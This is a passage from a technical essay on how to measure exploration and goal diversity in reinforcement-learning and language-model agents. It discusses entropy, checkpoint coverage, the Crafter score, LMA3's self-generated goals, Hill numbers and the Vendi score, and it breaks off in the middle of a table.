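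Many papers divide the entropy by log N, where N is the number of cells, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. This scaling makes differences between agents look small. On a grid of 2,500 cells, normalised entropies of 0.95 and 0.90 correspond to effective numbers of about 1,691 and 1,143 cells, so the first agent's effective coverage is about 48% larger.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, entropy distinguished agents that coverage could not. Their method, SUN, picks goals for an agent to explore. It scores each candidate by dividing an estimate of how easily the agent can reach it by the number of earlier visits, so a goal scores well only if it is both reachable and rarely visited. They compared SUN with random actions and with two other methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, that train several estimators of reachability. AdaGoal picks the goal on which the estimators disagree most, while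 DISCOVER adds the average estimate to the disagreement.

Three of the test environments were gridworlds, small maps made of tiles, where the agent tried to take every action on every tile. ThreeRoom has three sealed rooms, and the agent starts in one of them at random. FourRoomStuck has a room the agent can enter but not leave. GridMaze has a narrow passage near the start. The table gives coverage first and normalised entropy second, each averaged over all of training and over 20 runs.

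| Method | ThreeRoom | FourRoomStuck | GridMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.996 / 0.944 | 0.997 / 0.977 | 0.998 / 0.988 |
| AdaGoal | 0.994 / 0.901 | 0.994 / 0.964 | 0.996 / 0.973 |
| DISCOVER | 0.994 / 0.920 | 0.995 / 0.952 | 0.996 / 0.954 |
| Random actions | 0.996 / 0.942 | 0.992 / 0.915 | 0.997 / 0.910 |

All four methods, including random actions, reached full coverage early on, so coverage alone doesn't distinguish them. SUN ranks first by entropy in all three gridworlds, and maps of the visits are consistent with this. In GridMaze, for example, AdaGoal and DISCOVER concentrated their visits near one corner.

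The ThreeRoom column is a reason to be cautious about treating high entropy as a sign of skill, though. Random actions nearly tied with SUN there and beat both AdaGoal and DISCOVER. AdaGoal did worse because it kept choosing goals in rooms it could not enter, and DISCOVER because it favoured goals close to where it started.

The environment also limits how even the visits can be. In ThreeRoom, the agent starts in the third room only 5% of the time and in each of the others 47.5% of the time, and it can't move between rooms. If all episodes last equally long, the effective number of rooms is exp(0.857), or about 2.36, rather than 3, however well the agent explores.

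Entropy can even fall when an agent reaches something difficult. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a hanging rod back and forth to build up momentum, so it passes through common positions whenever it goes to a rare one. Random actions had the highest entropy of any method there, 0.947 against SUN's 0.934, but their coverage was 0.739 against SUN's 0.827. Coverage was the better guide in this case, and it also separated the methods well wherever states were hard to reach. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, average coverage was 0.645 for SUN and 0.129 for random actions.

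Both measures break down when a grid has many dimensions. With 50 divisions per dimension, two dimensions make 2,500 cells and six make more than 15 billion. Yang and colleagues ran into this with a version of LunarLander that tracks the craft's full state. Almost every state fell into its own cell, so each occupied cell had about one visit, and entropy depended only on the number of occupied cells, which coverage already measures. Coarser cells don't solve the problem, because they hide how visits are spread within each cell. Yang and colleagues show two sets of visits that fill the same nine cells equally and so have the same entropy, although one set is tightly bunched within each cell and the other is spread out.

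For that environment, they dropped the grid and used the distance from each visited state to its tenth-nearest neighbour. Long distances mean the visits are spread out, and the entropy estimate based on them differed between the two sets. The estimate still depends on a choice of scale, since somebody has to decide how many metres of height count as much as one degree of tilt.

### The noisy television

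Random input can inflate any of these measures, depending on what the cells record. The best-known experiment on the noisy TV problem, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), concerns agents' behaviour. The researchers rewarded agents in a simulated three-dimensional maze for encountering things they had failed to predict. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The television greatly slowed the agents' progress towards the end of the maze, although some still learned to get there in longer runs.

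Suppose an agent spends 1,000 steps standing still and changing channels on a television. If the cells record the agent's position, it has covered one cell, the effective number is 1, and the failure to explore is obvious. If the cells record what is on the agent's screen and every picture is new, the agent has entered 1,000 cells once each. The effective number is then 1,000, the highest possible for 1,000 visits, so the agent appears to explore perfectly.

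This is an extreme version of a general problem with images. Yang and colleagues concede that counting visits is of little use when agents observe the world through images, because nearly every image is unique and all the counts are about the same. A random agent is a useful control, because if it scores nearly as high as the agent under test, the score may be measuring variety in the environment. In ThreeRoom, for example, random actions matched SUN because the random starting rooms and ordinary wandering accounted for most of the score.

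### Crafter and its score

Checkpoints avoid some of this trouble because someone has chosen each one as important. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent has to find food, water and a safe place to sleep, fight off monsters, and collect materials for tools. It sees a small image of its surroundings and its inventory, and picks from 17 actions. The game generates a new map for every episode, so memorising a route doesn't help. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

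Hafner defined 22 achievements. Some are independent of one another, such as drinking water and collecting a sapling, while others form a long chain. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace in turn requires stone, which requires a wooden pickaxe. An agent can therefore show both breadth and depth. The test has two versions, each allowing a million steps. In one, agents receive a reward for achievements, and in the other they have to rely on their own learning signals.

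For each achievement, the success rate sᵢ is the percentage of all training episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once. The Crafter score combines the 22 rates:

S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1.

This is a geometric mean with 1 added to each rate and subtracted at the end, so that a single zero doesn't reduce the score to zero. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time at everything scores 10. An agent with 100% on eleven achievements and 0% on the other eleven scores √101 − 1, or about 9, although its average success rate is 50%. An agent that occasionally succeeds at everything can therefore score slightly higher than one that has mastered half of the list.

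The logarithm also gives more weight to first successes. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the sum, while raising it for wood from 90% to 95% adds only 0.05. Hafner argues that this suits agents without an outside reward, since they may stop pursuing a task after doing it a few times.

The Crafter score suits agents that explore on their own only up to a point, because it uses success rates over all training episodes. A million steps contain at least a hundred episodes, so an agent that unlocked each of the 22 achievements exactly once would have a success rate of at most 1% on each and a score of at most 1. Random actions score 1.6, mostly from easy achievements such as waking up after sleep. A simple count of unlocked achievements would give the first agent 22 out of 22. Because the Crafter score mixes discovery with frequency, an evaluator who wants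 to know what an agent has ever discovered should report this count next to the score.

### Exploration Checkpoint Coverage

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, apply the same idea to agents built on language models. They put an agent in an unfamiliar environment with no task and ask it to find out as much as it can. For each copy of the environment there is a list of M checkpoints, c₁ to c_M, and the score for an exploration trajectory τ is

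ECC(τ) = (1/M) Σ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ],

where the bracket is 1 if the agent reached, observed or verified the checkpoint and 0 if it did not. ECC stands for Exploration Checkpoint Coverage.

A program lists the locations, objects and *affordances* in the states that an agent could reach according to the game's internal data. Affordances are things the environment lets an agent do, such as opening a particular drawer. The program then removes duplicates and filters the list by relevance. Another program matches the agent's text log against the list, so no language model has to judge the result. A location counts when the agent receives its description, an object when it appears after the agent has interacted with or examined something, and an affordance when the agent successfully carries out the action.

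Ye and colleagues used three text environments. ALFWorld is a set of household rooms with things to pick up, open and switch on. ScienceWorld is a house and yard with instruments and materials for simple experiments. In TextCraft, agents gather materials and work out recipes for making things from them. Agents had up to 100 steps but could stop earlier. The table shows the share of checkpoints each model covered, with the average number of steps it took in brackets.

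| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average change in later task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% (37) | 32.1% (63) | 15.2% (51) | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 11.2% (12) | 15.4% (7) | 11.3% (9) | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% (19) | 29.3% (88) | 20.6% (22) | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 32.8% (36) | 12.9% (43) | 10.8% (15) | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 36.8% (23) | 33.7% (98) | 22.1% (66) | −1.7 |
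| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% (25) | 38.7% (51) | 57.6% (31) | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% (62) | 89.3% (98) | 82.5% (97) | +8.6 |

Training a model to complete tasks made it worse at exploring. Qwen3-4B's average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after this training. In one bedroom, a task-trained model read the opening description, answered "done" and stopped, scoring zero. Using more steps did not guarantee more coverage. In ScienceWorld, LLaMA3.1-8B used nearly the whole step budget but covered less than GPT-4.1, which used about half as many steps.

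The last column shows whether the exploration was useful. After exploring, each model wrote notes on what it had learned. Ye and colleagues then compared how well the same small model, Qwen3-4B, did on tasks with and without each set of notes, so any difference came from the notes. Only the notes from the two models with the highest coverage helped on average. Among the others, more coverage did not mean less harm. Task-trained Qwen3-4B covered less than the original model, but its notes did less harm. In a separate ALFWorld test, notes from only ten steps of exploration reduced success for both explorers compared.

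This is reasonable but limited evidence that high coverage goes with useful knowledge. It covers only seven models, and the two that helped are also stronger in other ways, such as writing clear notes. The lists are also biased towards what the tasks need. In ALFWorld, the listed objects are the task-relevant items and containers, so coverage and later success partly measure the same thing.

### Training on the measure

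Ye and colleagues then used ECC as a reward. The model explores each environment eight times, and training makes the attempts with above-average coverage more likely and the others less likely. They compared training only on tasks, training only on exploration, and a mixture with five task attempts for every exploration attempt. The figures are success rates on later tasks, averaged over the three environments.

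| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to the task | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, straight to the task | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Mixture | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

When they could explore first, models trained on exploration did better and other models did slightly worse. Surprisingly, exploration training alone roughly doubled Qwen3-4B's success, without any reward for completing a task. This may be partly because models trained on exploration repeat actions less often. In failed attempts, the task-trained model repeated actions 63% of the time, compared with 25% for the model with mixed training.

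On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B did best with five exploration attempts for every task attempt. At that ratio, it succeeded 79.5% of the time when it went straight to the task, but only 73.2% when it explored first.

Once a model has trained on a measure, a high score is weaker evidence of exploration. The model may have learned what checkpoint lists usually contain, such as opening every container and picking up every object, and this routine would score well without exploring what else the environment allows. The gains in task success are a useful check because the exploration reward did not directly include tasks. Ye and colleagues also altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an action requires and adding distracting objects. The model with mixed training lost less of its performance than the task-trained one. Its learned habits were therefore useful beyond the original layouts, but all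 of these tests still took place in the kind of household the checkpoints describe. Measuring exploration after such training requires a second list, preferably one built on different principles.

### Discoveries that are not on the list

A checklist leaves out behaviors its author didn't think of, and Hafner's own experiments include several examples. He trained a DreamerV2 agent on Crafter for 50 million steps with the game's reward. The agent dug tunnels, built bridges across lakes, blocked arrows with stones, and shut itself in caves at night to keep zombies out. It also planted groups of saplings and defended them for food.

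The 22 achievements include placing a stone but not building a bridge. The agent unlocks the stone achievement with the first stone it places, and placing more in the same episode doesn't change the rate. An agent that drops a single stone on the grass therefore has the same entry as an agent that crosses a lake on a bridge of stones, and the score doesn't reflect the bridge.

Any list of checkpoints is finite, so better checkpoints would not remove the limit. Claude Opus 4.5 already covered 96.8% of the ALFWorld checkpoints, so that list can hardly distinguish it from a better explorer. Ye and colleagues build their list from the game's internal data, which makes it more thorough. But that data describes rooms, objects and permitted actions one at a time. If an agent arranged mugs in a pattern on the floor, the program would credit it only with picking up and putting down mugs.

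Grids have the same limit, though it is less obvious. A grid over positions can record a visit to an unexpected place within its bounds, but not a new route to that place.

Hafner expected that Crafter would need new achievements as agents improved. Adding "build a bridge" after watching an agent build one is sensible, but the longer list then favours that agent over earlier ones whose behaviour nobody examined as closely. Evaluators can reduce this bias by storing complete trajectories and rescoring every old run when the list grows. They also need to look at a sample of the stored runs, since the coverage figure does not show whether anything is missing from the list.

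## Counting goals and sorting them into kinds

When agents set their own goals, an evaluator can count those goals instead of using a checklist. The count has no fixed ceiling, but the evaluator has to decide when two descriptions mean the same goal and when two goals belong to the same kind.

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LMA3, an early example. LMA3 uses a version of GPT-3.5 that newer models have long since surpassed, but the problems with counting its goals don't depend on the model.

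### How LMA3 produces goals

LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The kitchen always starts in the same state, and an episode lasts 25 steps. At each step, the agent picks one of the 30 to 50 available actions, out of 143 in the whole game. The agent receives no list of goals and no rewards. Instead, a language model does three jobs.

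The *goal generator* receives the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It uses these to write a new goal and a plan that combines two to four of the goals already reached. In one case, it proposed a meal of fried potato and roasted apple served on a dining chair. The plan was to fry the potato, cook the apple in the oven and put both on the chair.

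The *relabeller* reads the record after each episode and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, with the step at which it completed each one.

The *reward function* uses the same record to check whether the agent achieved the proposed goal, each part of the plan, and each goal on the relabeller's list. The last check is a precaution, since a language model may describe things that never happened.

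The agent learns by storing, for each description, the shortest sequence of actions that has achieved it. It carries out a plan by replaying the stored sequences one after another. To explore, it sometimes cuts the last sequence short, then takes random actions, favouring those it has rarely used. Replaying works because the kitchen never changes. Colas and colleagues chose this very simple method to save money on calls to the language model, and they were studying how to generate goals rather than how to learn robust skills.

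In the first episode, the agent acts at random. From then until episode 4,000, it picks its goals at random from those the relabeller has found and the reward function has accepted. After that, the goal generator supplies the goals.

### Nine thousand descriptions

Colas and colleagues ran each version of the agent five times, with different random seeds. In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 found about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. The researchers compared it with a conventional agent trained on 69 hand-written goals, whose count could never exceed 69.

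Colas and colleagues also tested three reduced versions. The full version's relabeller was given 11 fairly elaborate example descriptions, such as "find out whether the keyholder has something on it", which they call human tips. All three reduced versions used simpler examples, such as "roast a white onion". The second also removed the goal generator, and the third instead removed the instructions to reason step by step before answering.

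The tips produced a lasting increase in the number and variety of goals, while the goal generator added only a little. Removing the step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced variety. The tips also made the goals somewhat more abstract, judging by the words in them.

It is unclear how much of the increase came from new behaviour. The tips changed only the relabeller's examples, so they could have raised the count by producing more varied descriptions of the same cooking. They could also have changed what the agent did, because it later pursues the goals that the relabeller describes. To find out, a single relabeller could describe stored episodes from both versions. If the difference in counts disappeared, the tips had mainly changed the wording.

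As a partial check, Colas and colleagues searched each trained agent's stored action sequences for any that achieved the 69 hand-written goals, without letting the agent act again. Most of these goals apply a verb such as "fry", "slice" or "pick up" to an object in the kitchen.

| Version | Success on the 69 goals |
|---|---|
| LMA3 | 98% |
| Without tips | 99% |
| Without tips or goal generator | 98% |
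| Without tips or step-by-step reasoning | 96% |
| Conventional agent trained on the 69 goals | 100% |

Success rates were lower before this search because the relabeller sometimes missed one of the 69 goals and described something else from the same episode.

The versions differed greatly in how many goals they described, but by only three percentage points on this test. Describing more goals therefore didn't make the agents better at ordinary kitchen tasks. Two of the five full LMA3 runs and three of the five runs without tips achieved the hardest of the 69 goals, which was to prepare and eat the recipe in the game's cookbook. The extra descriptions could still reflect abilities that the list doesn't test, since Colas and colleagues intended the list only as a minimal requirement.

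Colas and colleagues give more direct evidence that many of LMA3's goals were variants of one another. They found that the complex goals from the goal generator all involved preparing a recipe, with different ingredients or properties such as "vegetarian" or "colorful". They attribute this to how narrow the kitchen environment is.

### Synonyms and first words

In a count of distinct descriptions, every change of wording counts as a new goal. In one of LMA3's plans, the agent was to "pick up" an apple and "take" a potato, then put the potato in the "kitchen cabinet" and the apple in the "cupboard". Picking up and taking are the same action here, and the cabinet and cupboard are apparently the same piece of furniture.

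Such synonyms inflate the count of goals. If the relabeller uses three verbs for putting something down and two names for the cupboard, there are six ways to describe putting an apple in the cupboard, and the seven ingredients together give 42 descriptions. An evaluator who counts descriptions would report 42 goals, when there are only seven, which most people would call variants of one kind. Instructing the relabeller to give the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" probably made this worse.

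Colas and colleagues approximated kinds of goals by grouping goals by the stem of their first word, so that "slice" and "slicing" count as one. The first word usually names an action because the relabeller was instructed to start every goal with a verb. "Slice the apple" and "slice the potato" therefore fall into one group, which removes much of the inflation in the goal count.

However, sorting goals by their first words separates some that belong together. "Grab the apple", "take the apple" and "pick up the apple" fall into three groups because their first words have different stems. Sorting this way also groups different behaviours together. Three of the elaborate examples in the relabeller's prompt were finding the pantry, finding a knife and cutting a potato with it, and finding out whether a keyholder was empty, and all three would count as "find". A goal with several parts is sorted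 only by its first verb, so "roast an onion and a bell pepper and fry carrots" is grouped with plain roasting. Colas and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The two errors change the number of groups in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Their sizes depend on the relabeller's vocabulary, which can differ between the agents being compared.

### Later agents and fixed lists

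Newer agents have the same problem in other forms. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an agent that chose its own programming tasks over many runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, and several checkers for perfect and square numbers. If we counted titles, each program would be a new task, although many of them do little more than test a number. The agent also sometimes chose a task it had already finished because it had not recorded finishing it.

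*HERAKLES* (2025), which trains an agent's high-level and low-level policies together, warns of a combinatorial explosion as goals become more complex. For LMA3, a list of 60 known goals allows 3,540 ordered pairs and more than 200,000 ordered triples, so the agent has very many possible plans even if it never learns another basic action.

Cloos and colleagues counted their island agents' activities using a fixed list of labels instead of free descriptions, so synonyms can't inflate the count and the same labels apply to every agent. They wrote the 25 labels after replaying recordings, and grouped them into five categories: building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments. A language model then read each hour's transcript and gave one label to every stretch of activity lasting at least five minutes.

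The count can never exceed 25, and Cloos and colleagues point out that the list limits the diversity they can detect. The agent that spent most of its time drawing made 29 ground figures, but they all fall under "ground pattern", so they count as one category and at most six labels. Each category also has one label for unlisted activities, so an agent's count rises by one for the first unlisted sport it invents but not for later ones.

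Even a fixed list contains debatable distinctions. "Tower" and "tall tower" are separate labels, though a tall tower is just a tower with at least ten blocks.

### Hill numbers and the stem h-index

Once goals are in groups, the evaluator still has to combine the group sizes into a score. Colas and colleagues use Hill numbers, the family of measures that includes the effective number. If pₛ is the share of an agent's distinct goals that have stem s, then

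D^q = (Σ pₛ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The parameter q sets how much common stems count compared with rare ones. At q = 0, every stem that occurs contributes 1, so D⁰ is the number of distinct stems, which ecologists call *richness*.

At q = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so D¹ is defined as a limit. Taking logarithms gives

log D^q = log(Σ pₛ^q) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, the sum approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches 0, so the numerator and denominator of the fraction both approach 0. Differentiating each with respect to q gives Σ pₛ log pₛ in the numerator and −1 in the denominator. The limit is therefore −Σ pₛ log pₛ, which is the entropy H, so D¹ is exp(H), the familiar effective number.

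At q = 2, the formula becomes 1/Σ pₛ², which depends even more on the common stems.

Suppose agent A has 100 goals, of which 97 are about slicing and one each about frying, opening and tidying. Agent B has 40 goals, ten of each kind.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 100 | 40 |
| Richness (q = 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Effective number (q = 1) | 1.18 | 4 |
| Effective number (q = 2) | 1.06 | 4 |
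| Stem h-index | 1 | 4 |

For agent A, the slicing goals contribute 0.030 to the entropy and the three rare goals together contribute 0.138. The total is 0.168, and exp(0.168) is about 1.18. Agent A has more goals, the two agents have equal richness, and agent B does clearly better on every measure that accounts for how evenly the goals are spread.

In the standard reading, a higher q gives more weight to common categories. Colas and colleagues say instead that a lower q emphasises the diversity of species (here, types of action) and a higher q emphasises the diversity of individuals (here, such things as the objects involved). This is misleading, because the formula uses only the shares of the stems and ignores how goals with the same stem differ. If agent A found another 97 things to slice, it would have more individual variety, but D¹ would fall from 1.18 to 1.10.

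Any mistakes in the groups also carry over into Hill numbers. If the relabeller used two verbs equally often for each of agent B's kinds, B would have eight stems and an effective number of 8, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

The *stem h-index* is the largest number h such that h stems have at least h goals each. It is adapted from the h-index for researchers, which counts papers and citations instead of stems and goals. Stems with only one goal hardly affect it, so a stray word from the relabeller changes the score little. But the score depends on both the number of kinds and the number of goals in each, so an agent with 20 kinds and three goals in each would score 3, below agent B's 4.

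All these scores count each distinct goal an agent has found once, however often the agent pursued it, so they don't measure how evenly it spreads its choices among those goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave people and language models a game with six potions to learn to brew. Players chose a potion on each of 144 rounds. The average entropy of their choices was 1.67 for people and 0.12 for GPT-5, out of a maximum of 1.79 (log 6). These averages correspond to effective numbers of about 5.3 and 1.1 potions. All six goals were available to every player, so a list of available goals would not have shown that GPT-5 mostly repeated one of them. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but prompting it to reason step by step didn't broaden its choices.

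### Goals that no other run found

Diversity within a run doesn't show whether the agent found anything unusual, so Colas and colleagues also counted *unique goals*, which are goals found in only one run across all versions. LMA3 found more unique goals than the reduced versions did, and they made up a larger share of all its goals.

This comparison probably favours the full version. Only the five full LMA3 runs, out of 25 in total, used the elaborate examples, so an elaborate description from one of them could be duplicated mainly by the other four. The three reduced versions shared the same simple examples, so 14 other runs might easily produce the same simple description. A fairer test would compare each run with the same number of runs from its own version.

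Exact matching also treats paraphrases as different goals. If one run produces "stow the apple in the cupboard" and every other run produces "put the apple in the cupboard", the first goal counts as unique. Colas and colleagues partly dealt with this by measuring how far unique goals were in meaning from the others. They used a neural network to turn each goal into a *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. For each unique goal, they found the distance to its nearest neighbour among the goals from all the runs, then averaged these distances. LMA3 scored highest on this measure too.

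A good embedding puts "stow" close to "put", so a paraphrase gets a low novelty score. But the distance doesn't show how two goals differ, since an unusual ingredient or a complicated sentence could move a description away from its neighbours just as a new type of action could. Distances also tend to shrink as the pool grows, because each new goal is another possible neighbour. Evaluators can reduce this effect by drawing the same number of goals from every run.

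### The Vendi score

Hill numbers treat two groups as either the same or completely different. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, replace the groups with degrees of similarity. The evaluator chooses a function k, called a *kernel*, that gives 1 for two identical items and usually a number between 0 and 1 for others. For n goals, the similarities form an n by n table K. Dividing the table by n and calculating its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, gives n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. They take the place of the shares in the effective number:

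Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Suppose there are two goals, with similarity s. The eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s = 0, both are 0.5 and the score is 2. If s = 1, they are 1 and 0, so the score is 1. "Grab the apple" and "take the apple" might have a similarity of 0.9, which gives a score of about 1.22. Near-synonyms therefore add little to the score, and nobody has to decide whether to merge them.

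The choice of kernel still matters a great deal. If goals of different kinds have similarity 0, for example, the scores of agents A and B depend on how similar two goals of the same kind are.

| Similarity within a kind | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| 0 | 100 | 40 |

The Vendi score equals the effective number of kinds when the similarity is 1 and the number of goals when it is 0. At 0.5 the two agents nearly tie, and at somewhat lower values agent A leads. The choice of kernel therefore determines how much variants count, which the evaluator also has to decide when grouping goals.

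Many kernels also have a setting for scale. *seqme* (2025), a software library for evaluating biological sequence designs, gives the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), as the usual choice. Here d is the distance between two embeddings and σ is a width that the user picks. For two goals at distance 1, the Vendi score is 1.98 with σ = 0.5 and 1.25 with σ = 2.

Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, applied the Vendi score to skills in reinforcement learning, counting two skills as similar if their trajectories overlapped. Eight untrained skills scored 2.65, and eight skills trained to be distinguishable scored 7.62, close to the maximum of 8. The trained skills therefore went to different places, but all eight might still be the same kind of movement. Lintunen also used the Vendi score as a reward, with three different kernels. One made the skills head in different directions, another pushed them away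 from each other, and the third made them differ in how widely they roamed. The reward formula was the same each time, so the kernel determined which kind of diversity the agents learned.

The Vendi score also has a version for each value of q. *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) defines it by replacing the shares in the Hill formula with eigenvalues, and again defines q = 1 as a limit. Scores with different values of q are not interchangeable. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of website designs, reports a Vendi score of 12.0 for 73 sites at q = 2. When the researchers sorted the same sites into six groups and counted each remaining site as its own group, the effective number was 6.0 at q = 2 and 8.0 at q = 1. Comparing only the top part of each page raised the Vendi score to as much as 16.3.

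In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested the Vendi score and 20 other embedding-based measures. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one respect: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. They then scored each measure on how correctly it ranked the sets, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Six measures did well in all three respects on simulated data. None did as well on sentences from Wikipedia, where the Vendi score averaged 0.77 and the best measure, Graph Entropy, averaged 0.88. The most widely used measure, the average distance between all pairs of items, did much worse on the sentences than on the simulated data.

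No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a rise in any of these scores can't show by itself whether an agent found more kinds of goal, spread its goals more evenly, or found kinds that were further apart. Results for some measures also changed with the embedding model, and an embedding trained to recognise writing style failed to detect differences in topic. LMA3's goals are much shorter than typical Wikipedia sentences, so the exact ranking of the measures may not carry over to them.

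### Merging synonyms and checking the groups

Before merging any descriptions, an evaluator should label every run with the same relabeller, the same prompt and the same limit on goals per episode. Otherwise the count may reflect differences in relabelling. The evaluator should also remove descriptions of things that didn't happen. *AgentHER* (2026), a method for relabelling failed attempts by language-model agents, accepts a description only if the recorded observations support every factual claim in it and two language-model judges are each confident that the agent achieved it. This filter is sensible, but it would accept both "grab the apple" and "take the apple", so duplicates would still need to be merged.

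The next step is to merge synonyms. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) merges overlapping notes about agents' behaviour by computing an embedding for each concept, clustering the embeddings, and replacing each concept with a representative of its cluster. The same steps work for goals. It helps to replace object names with the game's own first, so that "cabinet" and "cupboard" are already the same word.

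Embeddings can merge different goals, such as "open the fridge" and "close the fridge", because their descriptions share nearly all their words. Checking the descriptions against behaviour catches many such errors. If two descriptions are synonyms, every episode that achieves one should achieve the other, so a single episode in which the agent opened the fridge and left it open is enough to separate these two. But one shared episode doesn't prove that two goals are the same. An agent that opens its third container may achieve "open the trash can" and "open three containers" with the same action.

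People should then check a sample by hand, without knowing which agent produced each goal. They should compare pairs from the same group to find wrong merges, and close neighbours from different groups to find synonyms that the method missed. Random pairs from different groups are nearly useless, since most are obviously different. If the checkers find 8 wrong merges in 100 pairs, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. Even if they find none, it could be as high as 3%. They should also check every group that contains only one goal, because one misread description adds as much to richness as a group of 97 goals.

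After merging synonyms, the evaluator still has to sort the distinct goals into kinds, using a separate written rule such as "goals that change an object in the same way are one kind, whatever the object". Two people can apply the rule independently to a few hundred goals and discuss the cases where they disagree. The evaluator can then report the number of descriptions, distinct goals and kinds, along with the effective number of kinds at q = 1. Repeating the calculation with a stricter and a looser clustering threshold, and with a second embedding model, shows how much these figures depend on the settings.

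## Measuring how abstract the goals are

Sorting goals into kinds doesn't show how widely each goal applies. "Fry the yellow potato" and "cook an ingredient" may well be the same kind of goal, but the second covers many more situations. Most people would call it more abstract. However, "abstract" can refer to at least four properties of a goal:

- *Generality* is the range of objects that can satisfy the goal.
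- *Composition* is the number of separate subgoals it contains.
- *Extension over time* is how much of a trajectory an evaluator has to examine to tell whether the agent succeeded.
- *Prerequisite depth* is the length of the longest chain of other goals the agent has to achieve first.

A goal can score high on one of these and low on the other three:

| Goal | Generality | Composition | Extension over time | Prerequisite depth |
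|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cook an ingredient" | Any ingredient | One part | One moment | One goal, picking it up |
| "Open the fridge and pick up the knife", with the knife on the counter | One fridge, one knife | Two parts | One moment | None |
| "Keep the fridge closed for all 25 steps" | One fridge | One part | The whole episode | None |
| "Collect a diamond" in Crafter | One material | One part | One moment | Nine goals |

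The first three properties depend on the goal's test. In their survey of autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues describe goals as constraints on one or several consecutive states. A constraint can be as strict as a single target state or as loose as "find a red object or a wooden one". Prerequisite depth also depends on the environment. If the agent started Crafter with an iron pickaxe, it would need to achieve far fewer goals before collecting a diamond, but the test for success would be the same.

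A goal's extension over time is also different from the time an agent needs to reach it. An agent needs many steps to get a diamond, but one look at the inventory confirms that it has one. Both differ from "temporal abstraction", which in reinforcement learning means treating a long sequence of actions as a single choice. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on temporal abstraction, concludes that it is still unclear what makes a temporal structure good.

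### Abstraction judged by wording

Colas and colleagues used two word lists to measure how abstract LMA3's goals were. The first measure was the share of goals containing "and", "two", "three" or "several times". The second was the share containing a category name, such as "ingredients", "container", "fruit" or "tool", instead of the name of a specific object. The version of LMA3 with elaborate examples in its relabeller's prompt scored higher on both measures than the versions with simple examples. The increase in category names was statistically significant but small.

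The first list is a rough measure of composition and the second of generality. Both misclassify even some of LMA3's own goals and prompt examples. One prompt example, about finding a spot with a view of two places, contains "and" but only requires the agent to reach one position. "Cook an onion first then cut a bell pepper" has two parts in a fixed order but contains none of the listed words. Neither list includes "or", so the choice of potato in "put a potato red or yellow in the kitchen cupboard" doesn't count towards generality. Neither list measures prerequisite depth.

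A high share of conjunctions can also come from a single kind of goal. For example, nearly all the complex goals from LMA3's goal generator were recipes. An evaluator should therefore calculate these shares separately for each kind of goal.

### Whether the wording reflects behaviour

A measure based on wording may reflect the labeller's style, because one trajectory has many true descriptions. If an agent puts a knife in a drawer, one labeller might write "put the knife in the drawer" and another might write "tidy up", which sounds more abstract.

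LMA3's prompts are a good reason to suspect this. The simple and elaborate prompts contained the same two example trajectories with different descriptions. For the same few steps of cooking, the simple prompt included "roast a white onion" and the elaborate one "slice and cook an orange ingredient". None of the simple descriptions contains a word from either list. Six of the elaborate ones contain a conjunction or number word, and two contain a category name. With the elaborate prompt, a relabeller that only imitated its examples would raise both shares, probably the share with conjunctions or number words more, which fits the published result.

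As with the goal counts, the prompt could also have changed what the agent did. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can hold the trajectories fixed. This means taking stored episodes from both versions of the agent and relabelling every episode under both prompts. Suppose the shares of goals with conjunctions came out like this (the figures are invented):

| Source of the episodes | Simple prompt | Elaborate prompt |
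|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with the simple prompt | 10% | 34% |
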